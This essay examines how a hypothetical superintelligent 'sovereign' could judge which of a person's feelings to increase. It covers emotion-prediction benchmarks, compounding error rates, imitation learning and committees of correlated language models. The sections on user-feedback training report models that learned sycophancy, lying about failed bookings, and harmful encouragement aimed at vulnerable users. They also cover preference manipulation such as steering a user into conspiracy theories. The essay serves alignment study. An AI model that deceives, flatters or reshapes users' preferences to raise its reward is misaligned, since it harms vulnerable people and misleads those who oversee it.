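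It would then maximise the predicted taste of a typical worker. Suppose nine out of 13 people laugh at a clip of a man falling off a ladder, and Alice is one of the four who wince. A model that fits the data well will predict laughter and be wrong about her. Mazeika and colleagues warn that their data do not represent individuals or a broad range of cultures, and they discourage using the data in deployed systems.

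### Newer predictors

*MME-Emotion* (2025) tested 20 general-purpose models that accept video as well as text, using over 6,000 clips and eight kinds of emotional task. The best model recognised emotions correctly 39.3% of the time. This score can't be compared directly with results from 2022 because the tasks and scoring are different. Newer models may do better.

Several tests from 2026 require models to do more than name one emotion. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) compared 11 models, including GPT-5.1, on how well they identified the dominant emotion and matched the full distribution of emotions. A model can get the dominant emotion right every time and still miss that a third of viewers felt something else. *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could divide a video into phases wherever the viewer's main emotion changes, and explain each change. Existing models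 struggled with both the timing and the explanations, though further training on the task helped.

Explanations matter because a model can predict the right feeling for the wrong reason. If a model predicts that Alice will smile at a clip because of the dog, but she smiles because of the child, a machine that relies on the model will show her more dogs. *StimuVAR* (2024), which used VCE among other data sets, scored the emotion and the reasoning together.

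The way researchers record reactions also limits what a model can learn. An earlier collection by the psychologists Cowen and Keltner, on which VCE's 27 emotions are based, reports only the share of people who chose each emotion for a video. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) treated these shares as intensities when comparing models with the collection. But if 30% of people choose fear, the share doesn't show whether they were terrified or slightly uneasy. A sovereign would need to know how strong Alice's fear was to weigh it against her amusement.

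### Facial expressions as a measure of feeling

A camera can record reactions without anyone filling in a form. EEV, a collection of 5,153 videos from 2020, takes this approach. Mazeika and colleagues call its labels "performative expressions", in contrast with the self-reports in their own data.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on facial expressions and found that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even within one situation. A scowl can also come from concentration or a bad smell.

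A person's face is useful evidence of what they feel but a poor measure of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alice is angry 10% of the time, and that she scowls 30% of the time when she is angry and 5% of the time when she isn't. By Bayes's rule, a scowl raises the probability that she is angry from 10% to 40%, so she is still probably not angry. If she doesn't scowl, the probability falls only to about 8%, because she usually hides her anger or shows it another way. A machine that rewarded itself for removing scowls would miss most of her anger and would often act when she wasn't angry.

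A better program for reading faces would not fully solve this. If a test's correct answers come from people who watched the same faces, a perfect score shows only that the program agrees with those observers, who may be wrong about the feeling. Programs are still some way from a perfect score. According to the survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), models recognise neutral and intense emotions more easily than subtle negative ones. These could include disappointment or mild regret, which would tell a sovereign a good deal about what Alice wanted.

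A video may also evoke a different emotion from the one it shows. A clip of a villain laughing shows joy but may frighten the viewer. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the two separately, with 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos, and found a marked gap in performance. A high score for recognising the emotion shown is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how Alice would feel.

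### Rewarding a model for a simulated user's feelings

The systems described so far only predict feelings. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) took the fourth step by using an emotion score to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.

The model talks to a simulated user, which is another language model with an invented personality, a problem to discuss and a hidden wish about how the conversation should go. After each reply, the simulated user works out how the reply made it feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward for the whole conversation is the last score divided by 100:

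reward = e_T / 100

Here e_T is the emotion score after the final turn, T. The model then learns from this reward by reinforcement learning.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and trained it on 500 scenarios. On a separate test with simulated users, its average emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The best commercial model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with the user very unhappy fell from 76% to 9%. The model lost little ability elsewhere, with its score on a set of mathematics problems falling from 77.8 to 76.6.

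The researchers call the reward "verifiable", a term from training on mathematics, where a program can check an answer against the correct one. In RLVER the simulated user follows set reasoning steps to reach each score, which makes the scores consistent and lets researchers inspect the reasons for them. But there is no separate correct answer to compare them with. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which these scores agreed well with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. This is some evidence that the simulation tracks how supportive a conversation is, but not that a real person would feel better the day after the conversation or handle her problem better. The main results come from simulated users, and other language models judged the trained model's empathy and insight.

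Human judgement enters when the developers choose what the simulated users wish for. There are eight wishes, each with 57 to 66 training scenarios. In 66 scenarios, the user believes she did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree. In another 66, the user wants help to reflect on what happened and grow from it, and in 57 she wants sincere praise for what she did.

Suppose Alice has quarrelled with her sister and was mostly to blame. If the simulated Alice wants to hear that she was not at fault, telling her so will probably raise her score and an honest reply will probably lower it. If she wants to reflect, the honest reply will probably score higher. The machine increases her good feelings in both cases, but whether this helps her depends on which wish the developers gave her.

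Training also made praise and empathy much more common in the model's responses, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues regard this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy, and it may well be for someone who wants to be heard. But Alice might prefer a plain answer about how to repair things with her sister.

The researchers also tried a simulated user who was harder to please, responding well to 33% of the approaches they tested, compared with 52% for the original user. The best model trained on the harder user scored only 66.4 on the usual test. Even when the harder user did the scoring, this model scored 44.7, while the model trained on the original user scored 59.6. The researchers suggest that a demanding user gives the model too little positive feedback early in training. If so, developers who want high scores have a reason to choose simulated users who are easily pleased.

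### Training on users' approval

Commercial chatbots have millions of users, many of whom rate replies by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

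OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to the model's memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, the honest reply scores higher. If the developers add the user ratings at half weight, the honest reply scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05. Training now favours flattery, even though the main signal has twice the weight of the ratings.

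Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases was specifically for flattery. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

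This was one release with several changes at once, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the buttons. But the case shows that a company can accurately measure what users approve of and still regret giving them more of it. A thumbs-up is also ambiguous. If Alice gives one to a reply that makes her angrier with her neighbour's landlord, OpenAI can't tell whether she liked the reply, wanted more like it or approved of it on reflection.

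Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the problem experimentally. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. The model had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations they tried. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful ways to please people:

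- When users in a therapy-like conversation said they wanted to take drugs, steal or act violently, the model encouraged them.
- When a booking failed and the user could not see the error, the model claimed that it had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, the model agreed strongly with their opinions, however extreme.

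The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Most of the simulated users now disliked harmful encouragement, and as few as 2% rewarded it. The model learned to identify the vulnerable users from their backgrounds, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A simplified calculation shows why training leads to this. Suppose there are 10,000 conversations, 200 of them with vulnerable users who approve only of harmful replies, and the rest with users who approve only of good ones. A model that gives everyone good replies gets 9,800 approvals, and one that gives everyone harmful replies gets 200. A model that can tell the users apart and gives each the kind of reply they approve of gets all 10,000. Average satisfaction rises from 98% with the first model to 100% with the third, which looks like a small success on a chart.

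Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem either. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored about the same on them as before. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

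Williams and colleagues simulated their users and designed the vulnerable ones to reward harmful replies, so the experiments can't show how many real users would do so. They do show that ordinary training can teach a model to find such users, even if there are only a few. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real people who were checking their answers. The GPT-4o case makes it harder to dismiss the simulations as unrealistic.

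A machine whose score comes from people can also raise that score by changing the people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that even asking someone for her preference helps to form it. People may give different answers depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A chatbot that talks to someone every day has many more opportunities to influence her preferences. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers monitor how a person's preferences change and keep the changes within limits, one of which is that she would endorse them on reflection. That would rule out much of the behaviour in these experiments, but it relies on endorsement, so adopting it means choosing one of the rules for the sign of a feeling.

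### What a perfect predictor would leave open

Predictions of people's emotional responses will probably improve a good deal. Mazeika and colleagues think machines could eventually make them better than people can, partly because heart-rate monitors and recordings of brain activity would give machines evidence that people don't normally have. Dorikka's sovereign doesn't need predictions, because it sees Alice's feelings directly, but it still doesn't know which of them to increase.

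Mazeika and colleagues used the video data to fit a model that predicts which of two videos is more pleasant from the emotions people reported for each. The model was right 51% of the time using joy alone, barely better than chance, and 89.6% of the time using all 27 emotions. It is a weighted sum like U = Σ wᵢfᵢ, with high weights for pleasant emotions and low weights for unpleasant ones. The data therefore seem to provide a sign and a size for every feeling, which the sovereign lacked.

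But the researchers asked the workers about pleasantness, so the weights reflect that. Sadness counts against a video because sad videos are less pleasant to watch. If the researchers had asked which video people were glad to have seen, a film of a funeral might have beaten one of a prank, and the same method would have given sadness a different weight. Either set of weights could predict the answers to its own question very accurately, so accuracy cannot show which question the sovereign should have asked.

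The researchers could instead ask people directly which of Alice's feelings a machine should increase. Suppose they collect answers about 1,000 of her feelings, and in 100 cases people wrongly say that the sovereign should reduce her grief. A model that reproduced every answer would make all 100 mistakes and score 100% on the developers' test. A model that got every case right would score 90%, and the developers would conclude that it needed more training.

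## How errors add up over many decisions

A sovereign that is nearly always right about Alice's feelings will still make mistakes if it has to judge them often enough. In *How do humans assign utilities to world states?*, Dorikka claims that the "conjunction of p(error)" across these judgements approaches 1. Dorikka presumably means the chance of getting at least one judgement wrong, because a conjunction would literally be the chance of getting every one wrong, which shrinks towards zero as the number of judgements grows.

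Let p be the chance that a single decision is wrong, so the chance that it is right is 1 − p. If errors are independent, one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all n decisions are right is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one error passes 50% at the 69th decision and reaches 63% after 100 decisions and 99.3% after 500. Cutting p to 0.1% only delays the problem, because the chance still reaches 63% after 1,000 decisions. To keep it below 5% over 1,000 decisions, the sovereign could be wrong no more than about once in 19,500 decisions.

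### When the chance does not approach 1

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that p stays the same, and that every decision needs a new judgement. The table shows how the chance of at least one error changes when one of these assumptions fails. In the two rows where p falls, k is the number of the decision, starting at 1.

| Case | After 100 decisions | After 500 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
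| Independent errors, p always 1% | 63% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| All errors have one cause, which has a 1% chance of being present | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| p falls as 1% ÷ k | 5.1% | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| p falls as 1% ÷ k² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| The sovereign labels 20 kinds of feeling once each, with p at 1% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Suppose the sovereign's errors can have only one cause, a false premise such as that Alice is always better off without grief. If the premise has a 1% chance of being false, there is a 99% chance that all 500 decisions are right and a 1% chance that all 500 are wrong. The average number of errors is five, the same as with independent errors. Real mistakes probably have both shared and separate causes. If a shared premise accounts for half of the 1% chance of error in each decision and independent slips account for the other half, the chance of at least one error in 500 decisions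 is still 92%.

If the sovereign learns as it goes, the chance that it ever makes an error depends on how quickly p falls. That chance stays below 1 only if the sum of all the ps is finite. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65, so if p is 1% ÷ k² on the kth decision, the chance never rises above about 1.6%. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so Dorikka's claim is technically true if p is 1% ÷ k, but the chance would take about 10³⁰ decisions to reach one half. In both cases, p falls only if the sovereign finds out when it was wrong, so more practice won't help if its training data has the wrong sign for grief and nobody corrects it.

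If the sovereign labels each kind of feeling once and reuses the label, n is the number of labels. With 20 labels, the chance of at least one error is 18%, however many decisions rely on them. But the right label can depend on the situation, as it does for fear. If each of the 20 feelings needs a separate label in each of 50 situations, there are 1,000 labels and the chance of at least one error is 99.996%.

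### What an error costs

The formula gives the chance of an error but not how much harm it does. Suppose the sovereign plays sad music on a day when Alice wants quiet, and she switches it off. If the chance of such an error is 1% per decision, at least one is almost certain in 500 decisions and she can expect about five, but they do little harm.

A fixed rule with a 1% chance of being wrong also gives an average of five errors, but as a 1% chance of 500 errors and a 99% chance of none. If the rule is wrong, the errors keep adding up for as long as the sovereign uses it. But a repeated mistake is easier to notice than scattered ones because it forms a pattern. If Alice notices after ten bad decisions and the sovereign changes the rule, she avoids the other 490.

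Some acts can't be undone, such as giving Alice a drug that permanently removes her ability to grieve. For these, the figure that matters is the chance of at least one error, because later good decisions can't make up for a permanent mistake. But only the irreversible decisions count towards n. If 100 of the sovereign's 10,000 decisions are irreversible and it gets 1% of them wrong, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake is 63%. If it takes more care over those 100 and reduces p to 0.01%, the chance falls to 1%. It must first recognise which decisions are irreversible, though, and it can be wrong about that too.

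### When one decision changes the next

A wrong decision can also make later ones harder. Suppose the sovereign treats Alice's grief as something to reduce and persuades her to miss her friend's funeral. She falls out with the friend's family, and the sovereign now has to judge feelings of guilt and resentment that its training data never covered.

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Recordings of a good driver show only the situations that a good driver gets into. If a program trained on them drifts towards the edge of the road, it has no examples of how to get back.

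Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the task has T steps, and the program is wrong with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. If each mistake affected only its own step, the program would make Tε mistakes on average. But an early mistake can leave it in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task, where it may get every step wrong. There are T opportunities for a first mistake, each with a chance of about ε, and each can spoil up to T steps. If J is the total cost and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

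J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, a program whose mistakes have no further effects makes 0.1 mistakes on average. A program that gets every step wrong after its first mistake makes about 4.9. Over 200 steps, the averages are 0.2 and 18.8, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the second program's mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to examples where errors grow this way.

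Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program acts, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The program then retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In this way it learns how to recover from its own mistakes. Apart from a small constant, the bound becomes

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the program gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake within two steps, u is about 2. With ε at 0.1%, the bound on the extra cost over 100 steps is then 0.2, compared with 10 for plain copying. If nobody can correct the mistake, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying. After Alice has missed the funeral, she can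 tell the sovereign that she wanted to go, which may improve its later decisions but can't undo the mistake.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the method to language models that fix software bugs over many steps. A larger model took some of the turns and recorded what it would have done on the others. After training, two small models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems on a standard test, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best competing method. On 100 problems set aside from the training collection, the gains were only 1 and 3 points. The competing method also trained on situations that the small models had reached themselves, so these figures probably understate how much training on such situations helps.

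### How far later work revised the quadratic bound

For plain copying, the quadratic bound turned out to depend partly on how the program learns. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replaced a simple count of mistakes with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Adding up these penalties fits the program to whole sequences of decisions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the program uses one rule throughout the task, the bound on its shortfall becomes

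shortfall ≲ H × log|Π| / n

In this formula, H is the number of steps, n is now the number of recorded demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of rules the program could learn. The shortfall now grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. If the program has to learn a separate rule for each step, the shortfall again grows with H². If the total reward has a fixed maximum, as when a task either succeeds or fails, the bound does not depend on the task's length. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards adjusted for length, longer tasks did not make the copies worse.

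Foster and colleagues also found that feedback during the task gives no general advantage under these conditions. But their main results assume that the expert's rule is among those the program can learn, and that the recordings show the behaviour it should copy. Either assumption could easily be false for a sovereign learning from Alice.

For example, her preferences may not fit a weighted sum of feelings. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that cannot represent the expert exactly. Even when one of the available rules is close to the expert's, standard training can choose one whose error is larger by a factor that grows with the length of the task. A statistically ideal method avoids this growth but needs an impractical amount of computation. Dorikka's sovereign could use that method because it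 has unlimited computing power, but an ordinary machine could not. It may need to try things out to learn which of its unavoidable mistakes do the most harm, as *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues.

Alice may also make mistakes in her own choices if we no longer assume that she reasons perfectly. If she errs at random on 1% of steps, the same formula as before, (1 − p)ⁿ, gives about 37% of 100-step recordings with no mistakes, but only 0.7% of 500-step recordings. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, proved that a program learning only from such recordings may need exponentially more data as the task gets longer to match an expert who makes no mistakes. If the program can ask the same error-prone expert about situations it reaches itself, the data needed grows much more slowly, at worst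 roughly with the square of the task's length.

This restores the advantage of feedback, but only against random mistakes. When the program has no information about what the expert's mistakes look like, the guarantee in effect holds only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If Alice consistently gives the wrong answer about her grief, the sovereign will get the same wrong answer by asking her again.

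Errors can grow faster when the program chooses an amount, such as how far to turn a wheel, instead of picking from a list. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances quickly die out. In their proof, the program faces one of two systems, and the recordings don't reveal which. Copying the expert closely enough to do well on the recordings destabilises at least one of them. A more complex program can avoid the problem in the cases the paper constructs, and so can recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) similarly finds that errors can double with each step in the worst case, and that predicting the expert's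 actions from earlier observations reduces the growth.

Those results concern robots, and nobody has shown that they apply to decisions about Alice's life. But a sovereign often has to choose amounts, such as how strongly to encourage her to see friends, so it shouldn't assume that its errors will grow only in proportion to the number of decisions.

### Why maximising picks out errors

A sovereign can go badly wrong in a single decision if it compares many options. Suppose 100 worlds are equally good for Alice, and the sovereign scores each with a random error that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The sovereign chooses the world with the highest score, which is the one whose score is most inflated by error. On average, that world looks about 2.5 points better than it is. The average overestimate is about 1.5 points for ten worlds, 3.2 for a thousand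 and 4.9 for a million.

When all the worlds are equally good, choosing the wrong one does Alice no harm, and the sovereign only overestimates how good it is. If the worlds also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 1 like the errors, the best score out of 100 averages about 3.5 points above the mean. Half of that is real quality and half is error. Maximising still helps Alice, who gets a world 1.8 points better than average, compared with 2.5 if the sovereign made no errors.

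Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the sovereign greatly overrates one world in every thousand, as it would if it scored a world only by Alice's feelings and missed the forged letters hiding her friend's death. It gives each of these worlds 20 points too many, which is almost always enough to put it first. The chance that a list of n worlds contains at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Worlds compared | Chance that the list contains a greatly overrated one |
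|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The compounding formula also applies within a single decision, where n is the number of options. A cautious adviser who suggests ten plans will probably never come across a greatly overrated one. A sovereign with unlimited computing power can compare every possible worldline, so it will almost certainly find one that is greatly overrated and choose it. Extra computing power therefore makes the result worse unless it also makes the scores more accurate.

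The sovereign can protect itself to some extent by trusting uncertain scores less. Suppose worlds differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the average world scores 0. A familiar kind of world scores 2, with a typical error of 0.5, and a strange one scores 3, with a typical error of 2. The best estimate multiplies each score by the share of its variance that comes from real quality:

estimate = score × 1 / (1 + error²)

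After the correction, the familiar world scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the strange one scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the sovereign should choose the familiar world. But if every score is equally uncertain, the correction shrinks them all by the same factor and doesn't change which world scores highest. The correction also relies on knowing how large the errors are, and a sovereign that doesn't know about the forged letters will think its score for that world is accurate.

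Developers face a similar risk when they train a program to maximise the score from a reward model, a second program that learned from people's ratings. GPT-4o's flattery and the simulated therapy conversations were a different problem, because the users really approved of many of the bad replies. More ratings of the same kind would reduce random scoring errors but would not have fixed this problem.

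### When Alice's preferences change

Dorikka assumes that Alice's preferences never change, but ordinary people's answers shift even when no machine is influencing them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as how many dependent children they had and how many years of life they would gain. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of the cases appeared twice in every session.

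On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the considerations were more evenly balanced. A machine that had learned someone's first answers perfectly would therefore soon fail to match some of her later ones.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's choices. The error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and general pattern of choices were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. Models of the unstable group also tended to lose accuracy as time passed after training.

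If these changes are noise, the sovereign should ask Alice several times and take her most common answer. If she has thought further and changed her mind, it should follow her latest answer. Keswani and colleagues found that they couldn't reliably tell from people's choices alone which had happened. Some people came to rely on fewer considerations, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. The study covered only days and used imaginary patients, so it can't show how much people's moral views change over years.

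A machine can also cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, also called Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She really does end up satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

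In another of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want more. Judged by his preferences at the time, the first one scores −100 and each later one scores +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so a machine that maximises this total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it doesn't work in every case. Clickbait pleases people immediately but later makes them trust the recommendations less, so a machine that plans one step ahead recommends it, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning length removes every incentive to influence people.

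This kind of influence also undermines corrective feedback, which relies on the expert's standards staying the same. If the sovereign's mistakes change what Alice wants, she may approve of them afterwards. The sovereign would record fewer and fewer errors, and its estimate of p would fall, even though Alice as she was at the start would object to more and more of what it did.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which of a person's preferences a machine should serve when those preferences can change. The table applies the rules to Alice.

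| Preferences the machine serves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The ones she has at each moment | It can gain by making her easier to please |
| The ones she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The ones she had at the start | It may stop her from changing her mind |
| The ones she would have developed without it | It can't help her to develop better ones |
| The ones she has at each moment, provided it never affects how they develop | It may be able to do very little |
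| The ones she has now, looking only one step ahead | It can still gain from tricks such as clickbait |
| One set that the developers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set she could come to have, each of which must prefer its help to inaction or be indifferent | Sometimes only inaction qualifies |

Serving the preferences a person had at the start can make her miserable, even though it seems to remove any reason for a machine to influence her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

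The last rule in the table is the most cautious. It allows the machine to influence Alice only if no version of her would rather it had done nothing. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction, because his original self objects to any conspiracy theories and his influenced self wants them.

Carroll and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences should count. But a friend who helps Alice usually considers a few options and can see how she reacts before doing more, while the sovereign searches every worldline for the highest score.

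## Asking a committee of simulated people

Dorikka's second possible fix in *How do humans assign utilities to world states?* is the simulated committee. The procedure might go like this:

1. The sovereign models several people, say eleven.
2. It gives them access to Alice's feelings and thoughts.
3. They discuss one feeling, such as her grief for her friend.
4. They vote on whether to increase or reduce it, and the sovereign uses the majority's answer as the sign of that feeling.

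The sovereign repeats the last two steps for each feeling. A committee has an advantage over a data set because its members can consider feelings that nobody has recorded, and they know whose feelings they are judging. The workers who rated videos knew nothing about Alice, but the members could see that she would refuse a drug that removed her grief.

The sovereign still has to decide what to ask them. If it asks "Should Alice grieve less?", the members can answer with their own views about how people ought to feel. If it asks "Would Alice want to grieve less if she thought about it carefully?", they have to predict her answer, and their prediction can be right or wrong. But by choosing the second wording, the sovereign has decided before the committee meets that a feeling counts as positive or negative according to whether the person would endorse it.

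### How much voting helps

Suppose that every feeling has a right label and that each member finds it 90% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of eleven is wrong only if at least six members are wrong:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are wrong. The sum is about 0.03%, compared with 10% for one member alone. The last column of the table uses the compounding formula from the previous section.

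| Members | Chance of a wrong majority on one feeling | Chance of at least one wrong label in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99.997% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 58% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that under these conditions a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If members are right less than half the time, the majority instead becomes almost certain to be wrong. Eleven members who are each right 40% of the time reach the right answer 25% of the time, and 101 such members about 2% of the time.

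If all the members make the same mistake on 5% of questions, perhaps because they all grew up believing that grief is something to get over, the chance of at least one wrong label in 100 is at least 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, even with a million members. If each member is wrong 10% of the time overall, voting removes nearly all their separate mistakes but leaves the shared ones, so the committee is wrong about half as often as a single member.

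The same thing can happen without a common upbringing if some questions are harder than others. Suppose each member is right 98% of the time about 90 easy feelings and 18% of the time about ten hard ones, which averages 90%. The majority will almost certainly be right about the easy feelings and wrong about the hard ones, so it will make about ten mistakes in 100, as many as one member would. Voting helps only where most members already tend towards the right answer, but the sovereign most needs help with the feelings that people easily misjudge.

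### What discussion does to the votes

People usually discuss things before they vote because each of them knows something the others don't. If one member has seen Alice visit her friend's grave every week, that member can tell the rest. Dorikka's committee gains less from discussion, because every member can already see everything Alice feels and thinks. Members can still offer new arguments or point out implications that others have missed.

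Letting the members hear each other's answers can also make their mistakes less independent. Suppose one of the eleven members speaks first, and each of the other ten has a 50% chance of adopting that answer and otherwise makes up her own mind. Each member is still right 90% of the time overall. But when the first speaker is wrong, each of the others is wrong 55% of the time, and the majority is wrong about three times in four. The chance of a wrong majority rises from 0.03%, when the members judge independently, to 7.4%. Over 100 feelings, at least one wrong label is again almost certain.

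The sovereign could hold a secret vote before the discussion and another after it. If the members start divided six to five and end up unanimous, it can check whether they changed their minds because of an argument or because of who spoke first. It could also run several committees that don't communicate with one another. Neither precaution corrects mistakes that the members bring with them.

### Mistakes that language models share

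Anyone building such a committee today would probably use language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger collection of 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

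Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when different companies had built them. A developer who picks the best available models for a committee is therefore likely to pick models whose mistakes overlap. When the only possible labels are increase and reduce, any two members that are both wrong must have chosen the same label.

Shared mistakes also make a committee harder to check. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, as developers often do when they have no answer key. Each marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

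*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation ρ, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

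n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. An unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 1/0.77, or about 1.3, while an unlimited number of people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to five independent people. Because people share errors too, even a committee of perfectly simulated humans would soon stop gaining from new members, but a committee of different language models stops gaining almost at once.

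In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Part of the shortfall may come from weak models outvoting strong ones, which a developer could fix by leaving out the weak ones. But the developer would need an answer key to identify them, and nobody has one for Alice's feelings.

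The sovereign can't rely on confidence to find the shared mistakes either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. The models were also highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample was small and the analysis exploratory, so the exact rates mean little, but the result gives no reason to trust a label just because models from two companies are confident in it.

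All these tests used questions with known answers, mostly about facts. Models might share fewer mistakes about feelings than about facts, or more, since much of what they have learned about grief and anger comes from similar text.

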